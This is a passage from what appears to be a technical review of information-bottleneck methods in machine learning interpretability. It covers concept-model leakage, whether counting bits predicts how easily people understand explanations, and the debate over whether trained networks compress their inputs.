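| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

The strong penalty removed the leak on the two artificial datasets, and accuracy fell to about the level that rounded concepts allow. It hardly changed the leftover information on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy stayed nearly the same, falling from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB with the strong penalty.

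On Shapes3D, another artificial dataset, the model with the weak penalty had only 2.5% leftover information, but it still predicted the object's shape perfectly, while models with rounded concepts were right 30% of the time. The leftover figure makes the weak penalty look better than it was because it covers only floor and wall colour, so it can miss a leak of the shape itself.

On CIFAR-10 and CUB, where leakage had been a problem, correcting several concepts could increase the error of an ordinary model. The minimal models with weak and medium penalties had the lowest errors, especially when the user corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, correcting concepts worked about equally well for all of them.

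### Penalising everything the scores carry

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, keep the usual losses for the concepts and the class, and add β times I(X;T), the whole complexity of the concept scores. Since T comes from X alone, the complexity of each score splits into two parts:

I(X;Tⱼ) = I(Tⱼ;Cⱼ) + I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

The first part is the information about the concepts that the layer is meant to carry, and the second is everything else it carries. Galliamov and colleagues penalise both parts, while Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second.

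In the four-species example, suppose the training score gains one point for each bit about the concept and one point for each bit about the species. The total penalty has weight β, and the penalty for leftover information has weight γ.

| Red-beak score | Bits about the concept | Leftover bits | Bits about the species | Points with the total penalty | Points with the leftover penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
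| Always the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 − β | 2 |
| Identifies the species | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 − 2β | 3 − γ |

With the total penalty, "beak only" scores best only when β is between 1 and 2. Below 1, keeping the leak scores better, and above 2, a layer that carries no information scores best. With the leftover penalty, "beak only" scores best for every γ above 1. Only the leftover penalty distinguishes leakage from concept content. Galliamov and colleagues tested values of β from 0.10 to 0.90, all of which would preserve the leak in this simplified setting.

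The leftover penalty also has weaknesses. One is that it treats justified uncertainty as leakage. If leaves half hide a bird's beak, a well-calibrated model might score "red beak" at 0.6. That score carries information about the photograph that the true concept does not, namely that the beak is hard to see.

The penalty also relies on the concept labels being accurate. On CUB, researchers often give every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote, even if the beak is out of view. A model could then recognise the species and infer the beak colour from it, and I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ) would still be zero.

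### Results with the total penalty

Galliamov and colleagues added their penalty to seven concept models on CUB and AwA2, and to five on aPY, a dataset of 32 everyday classes. The bounded version of the penalty replaces the mutual information with simpler terms, and the other version estimates it from samples. The table gives class accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset and model | No penalty | Bounded version | Estimated version |
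|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft joint | 70.8 | 72.7 | 72.6 |
| aPY, soft joint | 79.7 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AwA2, soft joint | 87.6 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| AwA2, hard joint | 85.3 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| AwA2, hard independent | 83.6 | 82.3 | 83.4 |

The large gain on aPY brings the model close to the 86.6% accuracy of a network without concepts. On AwA2, the bounded version lowered accuracy in four of the seven models and left one unchanged. On CUB, training the soft joint model for 1,000 rounds instead of 100 improved accuracy much more than the penalty did. After 1,000 rounds, accuracy was 79.5% without the penalty and between 80.6% and 81.0% with it.

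It is unclear whether compression caused the gains. Accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β changed from 0.10 to 0.90. In the soft joint model, the estimated I(X;T) was higher with the penalty than without it, although the penalty is meant to reduce it. Such estimates are not very reliable, but they do not support the idea that the method works by compressing the scores. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that ordinary models compress too much and lose useful information. The method also adds noise to the concept scores, which might help on its own.

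Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with two scores. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures how far each concept score differs from the true concept in how well it predicts the other concepts. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures how well unrelated concept scores predict a concept, and 50% means no better than chance. For the soft joint model on CUB, the bounded version lowered OIS from 4.69% to 2.01% and NIS from 66.3% to 62.3%. For the hard independent model, OIS fell only from 3.77% to 3.58%, well within the variation between runs. Both scores measure information about other concepts, so they detect leaked class information only if it also helps predict those concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that their leakage measures predict a model's response to interventions much better than OIS and NIS do.

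The leakage figures for the other two datasets need checking. On AwA2, the results for two of the models without the penalty are identical to those on CUB, including the standard deviations. Every average for aPY is also within 0.1 of the matching one for AwA2, which would be surprising for two different sets of images.

Galliamov and colleagues tested interventions by correcting groups of concepts one after another and averaging the accuracy over all the steps. In the soft joint model, the bounded version raised this average from 54.4% to 65.6% on CUB and from 84.8% to 91.5% on AwA2. They also report that accuracy rises steadily with each correction, but this conflicts with the CUB figures. The bounded version already had an accuracy of 72.7% before any correction, and a rising curve cannot average less than its starting point. The improvement over the ordinary model may still be real, but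 its size is uncertain.

### What CBM-Bench found in November 2026

Alshami and colleagues tested six models that learn from labelled concepts, training each three times on three datasets. Besides accuracy and CTL, CBM-Bench measures whether the evidence for a concept comes from the right part of the image and whether it looks similar across images. It also measures whether each true concept matches a single score, and how quickly accuracy changes as concepts are removed or restored.

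The three hard models leaked almost nothing. The three soft models (the ordinary model, CEM and the minimal model) leaked more, especially on the two datasets whose concepts are parts of objects. The table gives class accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Three hard models | Ordinary soft model | CEM | Minimal model | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72–73 | 70 | 73 | 74 | 73 |
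| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71 | 75 | 72 | 77 |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80 | 81 | 83 | 89 |

PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a classifier given the true concepts reaches about 12% accuracy. The minimal model reached 72%, so most of its accuracy must have come from information outside the concepts. The penalty, as Alshami and colleagues applied it, therefore did not create a real bottleneck.

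The minimal model also predicted concepts less accurately. It got 72% right on CUB and 77% on Pascal-Part, while the other models got 95% to 96% and 96% to 97%, respectively. Almudévar and colleagues had reported about 96% on CUB. The two studies used different networks and training settings, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear, but the method evidently needs careful tuning. CBM-Bench did not include Galliamov and colleagues' method.

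Simpler measures also affected leakage. On PartImageNet, giving the concept loss more weight reduced it steadily, though this made little difference on CUB.

Models with low leakage could still recognise concepts poorly. In one test, researchers edited bird pictures to change one feature, such as wing colour. The models detected the new feature only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse than chance. Alshami and colleagues think the models had memorised a list of concepts for each species, which a hard model can do with no measured leakage.

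### Whether a model should leak when concepts are missing

Rounding the scores is the most reliable way to stop leakage, but on PartImageNet it left a model that was wrong nine times out of ten. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so an accurate model needs some leakage. It calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds correctly when users fix its concepts. To encourage benign leakage, training should also minimise the class error when every concept has its true value.

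Parisini and colleagues give an example where leakage would be dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. None of the concepts covers this, so the model may store signs of spread in the score for tumour grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation could change for reasons unrelated to the grade. Espinosa Zarlenga's training might make the model respond better to corrections, but the doctor still could not tell from the concept scores that the spread of the cancer had influenced the recommendation.

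As a compromise, Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work add a separate, unnamed variable to hold useful information that the concepts lack. The named scores could then stay free of leakage without making predictions less accurate, and researchers could measure how much the prediction depends on the unnamed variable.

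## Testing whether fewer bits help people understand

Low complexity and high relevance do not guarantee that people will understand an explanation, because putting it into code need not change either quantity.

### The reversible-code argument

Suppose a fixed rule turns every explanation into a different string, and another rule turns each string back. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The coded version comes from the original alone. By the data processing inequality, it carries no more information about the input or the target than the original does.
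2. The original also comes from the coded version alone, so the same holds in reverse. Both versions have the same complexity and the same relevance.
3. Some reversible codes produce text that people cannot read.
4. No formula based only on complexity and relevance can therefore measure how intelligible an explanation is.

Changing β makes no difference, and neither does replacing I(X;T) with the entropy H(T), as in the deterministic bottleneck, because a code only renames the values of T.

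The code must stay the same throughout, because a text scrambled with a new secret key each time may carry no information for someone without the key. Xu and colleagues meet this condition by using RSA encryption with a known public key, so a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt the text.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (2026) gives an extreme case. X is a string of n random bits, and a one-way permutation scrambles it in a way that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The scrambled string still carries all n bits of information about X. Let Y be whether a randomly chosen set of positions in X contains an odd number of ones. A reader who has X can find Y by counting, but if n is large, a reader who has only the scrambled string can't do noticeably better than guessing in any practical amount of time. The proof assumes that one-way permutations exist, which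 nobody has shown.

One reply is to limit what the reader can compute, as usable information does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) also objects that Shannon information assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Its alternative, epiplexity, measures the structure that a limited observer can learn from data, and is mainly meant for choosing training data. Both measures use a program as the limited reader. A language model trained on text in a simple substitution code might learn to read it fluently. The coded text would then score as well as plain text, although most people would still struggle to read it.

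Another reply is to restrict the form of the explanation. Requiring it to consist of words from the review rules out a scrambled string, but the choice of words can still act as a code. The restriction also doesn't show which permitted explanations are easier to understand, so researchers have to test them on people.

### Interpretive efficiency

*Interpretive Efficiency* (Katende, 2025) proposes a score for how much task-relevant information a representation passes on. The score is a measure of usefulness divided by a reference value. In the paper's experiments, the score is an estimate of I(T;Y)/I(X;Y), the share of the available relevance that T keeps. In the two-bit film review, reporting the adjective A scores 1, noisy A scores 0.60 and patchy A scores 0.53. Reporting both bits also scores 1, because the score has no penalty for complexity.

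The score has to satisfy five axioms. It must lie between 0 and 1, must not rise when someone processes T further, must not depend on the choice of coordinates, and must settle on a fixed value as the sample grows. The fifth axiom is that if representation A can be used to simulate representation B, A must score at least as high as B. A readable explanation and a reversibly encrypted version of it can each be used to simulate the other, so they must get the same score.

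Katende tested the score on small images of digits and on artificial wave signals, with no human participants. The table shows some of the digit results. Principal components are weighted sums of pixels, chosen to capture as much of the variation between images as possible.

| Representation | Interpretive efficiency | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 original pixels | 1.000 | 96.9% |
| 64 principal components | 0.560 | 95.7% |
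| 64 random mixtures of the pixels | 1.404 | 96.8% |
| 16 principal components | 0.342 | 95.0% |

The first three rows are reversible recodings of the same images, so the axioms require equal scores. Katende attributes scores above 1 to uneven errors in the estimates. A more basic problem is that the method adds up a separate estimate for each feature, so information shared between features is counted many times. The total for the original pixels is 13.85, although identifying one of ten digits takes at most 3.32 bits.

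The same problem affects Katende's finding that 16 components keep only 34% of the information. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on ten equally common digits must have at least 2.9 bits of information about the digit, so the true share is at least 87%. Random mixtures of pixels got the highest score in the table, although a person could hardly recognise a digit in them.

### The understanding-workload study

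*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses the bottleneck to generate explanations and tests them on people. The explanations are of reward functions, which assign a number to each situation an AI agent can be in and so define what the agent should aim for. X is the situation, Y is its reward, and T is the group it belongs to. Participants saw a heat map in which every situation in a group had the same value.

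The study had two domains, each with a smooth and an irregular reward function:

- **Grid.** The situations were the 25 squares of a 5×5 grid. In the smooth version, one square had a reward of 1, and the reward fell by 0.33 with each step away from it. In the irregular version, every square had a random reward between −1 and 1.
- **Colours.** The situations were 122 colours. In the smooth version, the reward was the amount of blue in the colour. In the irregular version, two almost identical amounts of blue could be worth 0.5 and −0.5.

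The deterministic bottleneck produced maps with one to eight groups. To vary a map's usefulness separately from its complexity, Sanneman and colleagues also made maps for the wrong target, for example by grouping squares by column. Knowing which of five columns a square is in gives 2.32 bits about the square but may reveal little about its reward. Three targets and five levels of complexity gave 15 possible maps for each reward function.

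The study measured complexity in bits, but it did not test relevance, I(T;Y), in bits. It measured usefulness by distortion, the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the group, because mutual information ignores how large an error is. I(T;Y) also would not have worked on the irregular grid, where every square has its own reward. The reward therefore identifies the square, so any grouping's relevance equals its complexity unless someone first rounds the rewards.

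Of the 51 people who completed the grid survey and the 47 who completed the colour survey, 45 in each passed the attention checks and gave complete answers. Each participant saw one map for each of the two reward functions in their domain. The study measured three things:

- **Ranking.** Participants ranked squares or colours by the size of their reward or penalty. The score compares their pairwise orderings with the correct ones.
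- **Path.** Participants chose a shortest route across a grid that would collect the most reward. The best possible route scores 1 and the worst scores 0.
- **Workload.** Participants answered the six questions of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task is.

The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another.

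| Reward function | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Grid, irregular | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Only one of the four correlations between complexity and workload was significant on its own. The colour results may be weaker than they look, because their reported p-values of 0.06 and 0.11 match a one-sided test on 45 people. A two-sided test would give about 0.11 and 0.24. But when Sanneman and colleagues combined both answers from each participant and allowed for individual differences, workload rose significantly with complexity in both domains. This is reasonable evidence that maps with more bits take more effort.

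A correlation as strong as −0.97 for ranking suggests that people read the grid maps correctly, but not that they understood why the agent valued one square over another. A program that copied the values from the map would also do worse as the map became less accurate.

The path results for colours suggest that layout matters too. In the grid domain, the heat map covered the same grid that participants had to cross, but in the colour domain they had to look up each colour in a separate chart before planning a route. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step may have weakened the link between distortion and performance, although some participants also found the best route by guessing.

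They also acknowledge that they knew the true reward function, which the method needs to produce accurate maps, and that exact bottleneck algorithms may be too slow for larger problems.

### Whether bits predict effort better than length

None of these studies shows that bits predict effort or accuracy better than length does, because none of them varies the two separately. In the understanding-workload study, maps with more bits also had more groups, so participants may have been reacting to the number of groups. A new study could compare two grid maps that both have eight groups. A map whose groups are nearly equal in size carries 2.99 bits, while a map with seven single squares and one large group carries 1.64 bits. If bits matter beyond the number of groups, the second map should be less work. Bang and colleagues' human ratings of VIBI don't settle the question either, because the ratings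 used a single level of complexity, as Sanneman and colleagues point out.

An older experiment shows that effort can change even when the information does not. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people and analyzed the 367 who met their criteria. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about which food or medicine suited imaginary aliens, so prior knowledge could not help. The rules varied in length, how often terms recurred, and how many new concepts they introduced. Each extra line added about 1 second to the response time, and each new concept added about 6 seconds.

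Some rule sets gave a concept a name and defined it once, while others spelled it out wherever it was needed. A reader can convert either version into the other, so both contain the same information. But people were 8 to 13 seconds slower with the named version. Definitions added three lines on average, which would account for only about 3 seconds of the delay. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier study with a similar design, also found that naming concepts slowed people down, by 12 to 15 seconds.

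None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy in the 2019 study. The instructions told participants to put accuracy before speed, and the analysis left out people who failed the practice questions. In pilot tests, time pressure had lowered accuracy considerably. A more demanding explanation might therefore cause more mistakes when people are in a hurry.

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried to use information theory to predict how well people work with an AI. They gave 108 participants one of six kinds of support for choosing meals for someone with diabetes, and calculated an "explanation information load" for each kind. The load is a logarithm of the length of the text or the number of items on the screen, so it can't show whether bits predict anything beyond what length predicts. The reported values also don't match the stated formula. A chart with four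 bars should have a load of log₂ 4 = 2, but the paper gives 0.602, which is the base-10 logarithm of 4.

The load did not predict the results well. The chart and confidence levels had the same load, but only confidence levels significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004, compared with 0.092 for the chart). Participants rated their confidence and understanding highest with labelled pictures of the meals, which had the second-highest load. The paper also contradicts itself about which kinds of support improved accuracy. The abstract lists confidence levels, text explanations and the chart, while the results section reports significant gains for confidence levels and the labelled pictures.

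Other recent studies vary the content of explanations without measuring bits. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested AI support for breast cancer diagnosis, with explanations ranging from none to increasingly detailed. It concludes that overly complex explanations can increase mental demand, while clear and relevant information can reduce it. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) compared six types of explanation that differed in how much information they selected and whether they contrasted the decision with an alternative. No type was the most understandable overall, and preferences depended on the person and the context, which a single score for each explanation would not capture.

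Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, do separate length from information. They model the load on a listener or reader as

load = a × duration + b × entropy of the message

and divide the information that the person retains by this load. In their results, text is more efficient than voice. However, all 360 data points come from a simulation with assumed values for the user's mental capacity, so the result reflects those assumptions. Estimating a and b would require an experiment that varies duration and entropy independently and measures the effort of real people.

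## Measuring compression inside a trained network

Like an explanation, each hidden layer of a network is a summary T of the input, with complexity I(X;T) and relevance I(T;Y). The information plane shows each layer as a point, with complexity on the horizontal axis and relevance on the vertical axis, and the point moves as the network trains. A layer that kept only the information that predicts the label would leave less for a researcher to interpret, but since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether training produces such layers.

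### The claim that networks fit and then compress

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed analysing networks in this plane. Each layer receives only the output of the previous one, so by the data processing inequality neither quantity can increase from one layer to the next. They argued that a network must compress its input to generalise (predict well on inputs outside its training data).

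Their argument relies on an upper limit on the error in estimating relevance from n training examples. For a given number of labels, the limit is proportional to K/√n, where K is about 2 to the power of the complexity. Each extra bit of complexity therefore doubles the limit, and bringing it back down takes four times as many examples. The limit describes the worst case, so a network with high complexity loses the guarantee but may still generalise well.

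Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tested the idea two years later in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. Their inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary digits, each with one of two labels. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2, and nearly all the units used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded which combination of bins each layer's outputs fell into for each pattern. They repeated the experiment with 50 random sets of starting weights.

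During the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. Then, for thousands of epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this the compression phase and suggested that it largely explains why deep networks do not overfit. By the end, the layers were very close to the bottleneck curve.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the compression to randomness in training. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. At first, the adjustments from different batches mostly pointed in the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches outweighed this shared direction, and the weights drifted almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this drift erases details of the input that aren't needed to predict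 the label.

When Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained networks on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label, which does not fit the idea that compression helps. They describe this as overfitting that stopping the training early would avoid.

### Networks that generalise without compressing

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same two phases. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more widely used function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. In the ReLU layers, information about the input rose throughout training. Using a different estimator, they report the same contrast for larger networks trained on MNIST, although according to one caption the tanh network compressed only in its final layer.

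They explained the difference with a single unit that multiplies a standard Gaussian input by a weight and then applies tanh or ReLU. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between the input and the binned output, calculated with bins 1/15 wide, as in the 2017 experiment.

| Weight | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

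Weights tend to grow during training. With a large weight, tanh pushes almost every input close to −1 or 1, so the binned output contains little information beyond the sign of the input. ReLU has no upper bound, so its outputs for positive inputs spread over more and more bins as the weights grow.

Saxe and colleagues also questioned the other two parts of the theory. Linear networks generalised without compressing, and some networks compressed but did not generalise. Tanh networks compressed about as much when trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness between batches. The two phases of stochastic gradient descent also appeared in networks that did not compress, so random drift does not explain the compression.

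Their results are consistent with a weaker version of the theory. When only some parts of the input were relevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant parts. This loss happened while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could still rise.

### Infinite information in deterministic networks

A more basic problem is that the true complexity of these layers could not have fallen. An ordinary trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If the input is continuous, each additional binary digit of an activation typically provides about one more bit of information about the input. The number of digits has no limit, so the complexity is infinite.

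With a finite set of inputs, the complexity is finite but usually stays constant. Suppose X is one of 50,000 distinct images, all equally likely, and each image produces distinct activations. The activations then identify the image, so the complexity is log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, throughout training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that with functions such as tanh, distinct inputs almost always get distinct activations, even when a layer has fewer units than the one before it. ReLU can give several inputs the same activations by setting all the activations to zero.

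With 4,096 patterns, the complexity of the tanh layers in the 2017 experiment was therefore 12 bits throughout. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with smaller and smaller bins, the curves flattened out at 8.3 nats, which is 12 bits, so the fall measured earlier came from the bins. Deterministic targets cause a separate problem, which affects the bottleneck curve itself. The 2017 experiment avoided that problem by adding a little randomness to the labels.

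### What the bins measure

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted to know why the binned estimates fell so regularly if the true value could not. They added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, in training and in use, so that the complexity was finite and could change. A little noise barely affected accuracy. On MNIST, a network with a noise level of 0.1 made 51 errors on average, compared with 50 without noise, although a level of 0.5 raised the number to about 2,200.

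One example is a network with a single tanh unit and four equally likely inputs, where −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and 3 belongs to the other. After some training, the noisy output still distinguishes all four inputs, so the complexity is 2 bits. As the weight grows, tanh pushes the outputs for the first three inputs towards −1. When two of these outputs are too close to tell apart through the noise, the complexity falls to 1.5 bits. When the third joins them, it falls to 0.81 bits, which is exactly the information needed to identify the class.

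Compression here means that inputs of the same class form tight clusters. This compression also depends on the noise. With more noise, the first three inputs are indistinguishable from the start, and the complexity only rises as the two classes move apart.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same connection when they added noise to the 2017 network. Complexity rose as the activations spread out and fell as they clustered, and the binned measure rose and fell with it. They concluded that the binned estimates had been tracking this geometric clustering, which also occurs in networks without noise.

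Training does cause clustering, but clustering did not account for generalisation. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a penalty that kept the weights from growing too large, the compression disappeared and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. In the network that compressed, test loss began to rise after about 3,200 epochs while two of the layers were still compressing.

Binning also fails to show clustering in wider layers. In a convolutional network for MNIST, dividing each unit's range into only two bins still gave nearly all of 10,000 images a unique combination of bins. The estimate stayed close to its maximum in all layers, although individual units showed compression and distances between activations revealed clusters.

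### The case for the original theory

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby anticipated part of this objection in 2017. They acknowledged that mutual information cannot distinguish a simple deterministic rule from a complicated one, and proposed adding a small amount of noise to fix this. Binning can be seen as a substitute for that noise. The measured complexity then includes only distinctions that survive a small disturbance, which is arguably more meaningful than counting differences in the hundredth decimal place.

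Saxe and colleagues accept that bins act roughly like noise, but object that the networks contain neither. They also describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise equally well, but have different complexities once someone adds noise to their layers. In a later version of their abstract, they attribute the theory's claims to the assumptions needed to get a finite value for mutual information.

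Other findings suggest that compression is not limited to networks with functions like tanh. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network with leaky ReLU, which has no flat part, and it compressed. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi cite two later examples in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Gabrié and colleagues found compression with ReLU when part of the input was irrelevant, and Wickstrøm and colleagues found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image classifier. Shwartz-Ziv also included the two-phase claim in the thesis *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022).

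These replies make it plausible that many networks compress in some sense. But the claim that compression is necessary for generalisation still fails, because Saxe et al. and Goldfeld et al. both trained networks that generalised without it.

### Binary networks

Another way to get finite values is to train networks whose units can output only 0 or 1. A layer of ten such units has 1,024 states, so its complexity is at most 10 bits, and researchers can estimate it by counting how often each state occurs. In *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 of these networks on the 2017 patterns and three sets of images. They concentrated on narrow layers because, when a layer has too many possible states, every input gets its own state and the estimate equals the logarithm of the number of inputs. They argue that this problem undermines some earlier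 work, including *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022), which analysed networks with activations rounded to a limited number of values.

In a large majority of the experiments, the network compressed, with complexity at the end of training at least 25% below its peak. In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, complexity fell to just above log₂ 10 (about 3.3 bits), which suggests that the last hidden layer had settled into about ten states, one for each digit.

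But in the examples that Nothnagel and Geiger plotted, complexity was highest in the first epoch, with no initial rise. They think the starting weights explain this. Small random weights produce varied patterns in a binary layer, but in an ordinary network they put most activations into a few bins near zero. The initial rise in the 2017 experiment may therefore also have been partly an effect of the bins.

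They then compared complexity with accuracy on held-out data at the end of training, across different strengths of a penalty on large weights. Of 19 comparisons, 12 showed a significant positive correlation, meaning that layers with more information about the input tended to be more accurate. Only four showed the significant negative correlation that the theory predicts. The correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86, depending on the dataset and the network's shape. A layer can have low complexity because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it has learned little, and the horizontal axis does not distinguish the two.

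The networks are small, and two of the 12 positive results come from layers too wide for a reliable estimate. But this is still the best test so far of whether compression and generalisation go together, because the quantities are finite without a choice of bins or noise.

### A different measure of complexity

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, kept the idea of two phases but changed the horizontal axis. They start from synergy, the information that several features give together but not separately. For example, you can tell whether two random bits differ if you know both, but knowing only one doesn't help you predict it.

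The complexity term is the average of how much information each feature alone, and all the other features together, give about the network's correct outputs. With two fair input bits, a network that correctly outputs the first bit has a complexity of 0.5 under this definition, and one that correctly outputs whether the bits differ has a complexity of 0. The ordinary complexity of the output is 1 bit in both cases.

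Under the new measure, networks with each of the five activation functions in the study compressed, including ReLU, whereas only tanh networks did under the ordinary measure. The new measure also showed compression in ResNets, a family of image classifiers, and in some training runs of the language model BERT.

This does not settle the original dispute, because the new complexity depends on the network's inputs and outputs but not on its hidden layers. It has the same value for two networks that classify every example correctly, even if their hidden layers work in completely different ways. Westphal and colleagues also use bins for their main results and rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, which hides how large each movement is.

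Separate evidence suggests that synergy helps networks generalize. Among ResNets with 20 to 110 layers, those with more synergy between the image and random changes to it, such as flips, had a smaller gap between training and test performance (r = −0.79). Depth also varied across these networks, so synergy may not be the cause.

### Recovering a layer's input from its output

For each layer of nine trained image classifiers, Spiridonov and colleagues trained a simple decoder to reconstruct small patches of the layer's input from its output. The score is the share of the variation in the patches that the decoder recovers, so it is closer to usable information than to mutual information, and it is not meant to estimate Shannon information. It measures how much can be recovered of the layer's own input, not of the original image.

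Excluding layers that look at only one position at a time, the first layer scored about 1.0 and the last 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. Much of this decline follows from the design of the layers, which pass patches that vary in many independent ways through a limited number of output channels. The ratio of the number of independent ways patches vary to the number of output channels correlated negatively with the score in every network (−0.55 to −0.91).

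To see what training adds, Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with one of the same shape but with random weights. They could recover more of the input from the trained layers in some networks and less in others. So a layer that discards most of its input did not necessarily learn to do so. They examined networks only after training, so they did not test whether training has two phases.

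### Language-model training as lossy compression

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the information plane to large language models. Here X is the current token, Y is the next one, and T is the model's internal representation at that point in the text. Their measure replaces bins with random directions:

1. Scale each representation to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
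2. Compare it with a set of random directions and divide a total weight of 1 among them, with more weight on the nearest.
3. Average these weights over all the text, and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Repeat the calculation for each token separately. Complexity is the overall entropy minus the average entropy for a given current token, and relevance is the same with the next token.

They divide the entropies by their maximum and average them over the layers, so the results are proportions rather than bits. They can also define X and Y by longer runs of up to four tokens.

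Using 10,000 samples of web text, they followed the training of OLMo2, a family of models whose developers publish intermediate versions. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, relevance rose first and complexity then fell. The 7-billion model switched from the first phase to the second at about the time its prediction loss levelled off. The 1-billion model completed the first phase but compressed little afterwards.

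Across 47 models, the ratio of relevance to complexity correlated with average performance on six benchmarks (r = 0.52), but relevance alone did not (r = 0.08). Performance correlated more strongly with how much information the representations carried about which of two replies people prefer (r = 0.76). These are correlations across finished models, so they do not show that compression improves performance.

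Conklin and colleagues call the models optimally compressed when this ratio is close to 1. They acknowledge that the line where relevance equals complexity is generally looser than the true bottleneck curve. In the two-bit film review, a faithful report of the adjective is on the true curve and has a ratio of 0.53, while the noisy report has 0.60. The ratio approaches its maximum of 0.64 as the report becomes empty, so a higher ratio can also mean that the report has lost useful information.

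The line is not a strict limit for single tokens either, because a representation also depends on earlier tokens and may carry information about the next token that the current one does not contain. The results show that representations change in an orderly way during training when measured at the coarseness Conklin and colleagues chose. Like binning, their measure records how representations cluster.

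### A vision transformer that pays for each bit

Murphy's vision transformers are trained with noise in place, so the bits measured in them describe how they actually work. Image patches exchange information only through attention. Each model has 36 attention heads, three in each of 12 blocks. Each head turns its update for a patch into a short noisy message, and the rest of the network receives only a version of the update reconstructed from that message.

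The training loss adds β times the information in all the messages, estimated with the usual upper bound and a standard Gaussian reference. When β is large, most heads send the same uninformative message every time. At β = 10, only one head remained active, and 99% of patches received a message with an estimated information of less than 0.5 nats. Four heads were active at β = 4, fourteen at β = 1 and all 36 at β = 0.01.

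The single active head at β = 10 in effect sent one number, either positive or negative. Murphy looked at the patches whose messages carried the most information and guessed that the head signalled whether a patch was part of a repeated pattern. To check this, Murphy pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of each of 1,024 patches into its image. With more copies, the message moved further in the same direction. All three models, trained from different random starting points, had an active head that seemed to respond to repetition.

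This is good evidence about that head, but such a restricted model is only slightly more accurate than one with no exchange between patches. Murphy acknowledges a wide gap between these sparse messages and the dense communication in models that perform nearly as well as an ordinary transformer. Each setting of β also requires training a new model.

### Position in the plane and interpretability

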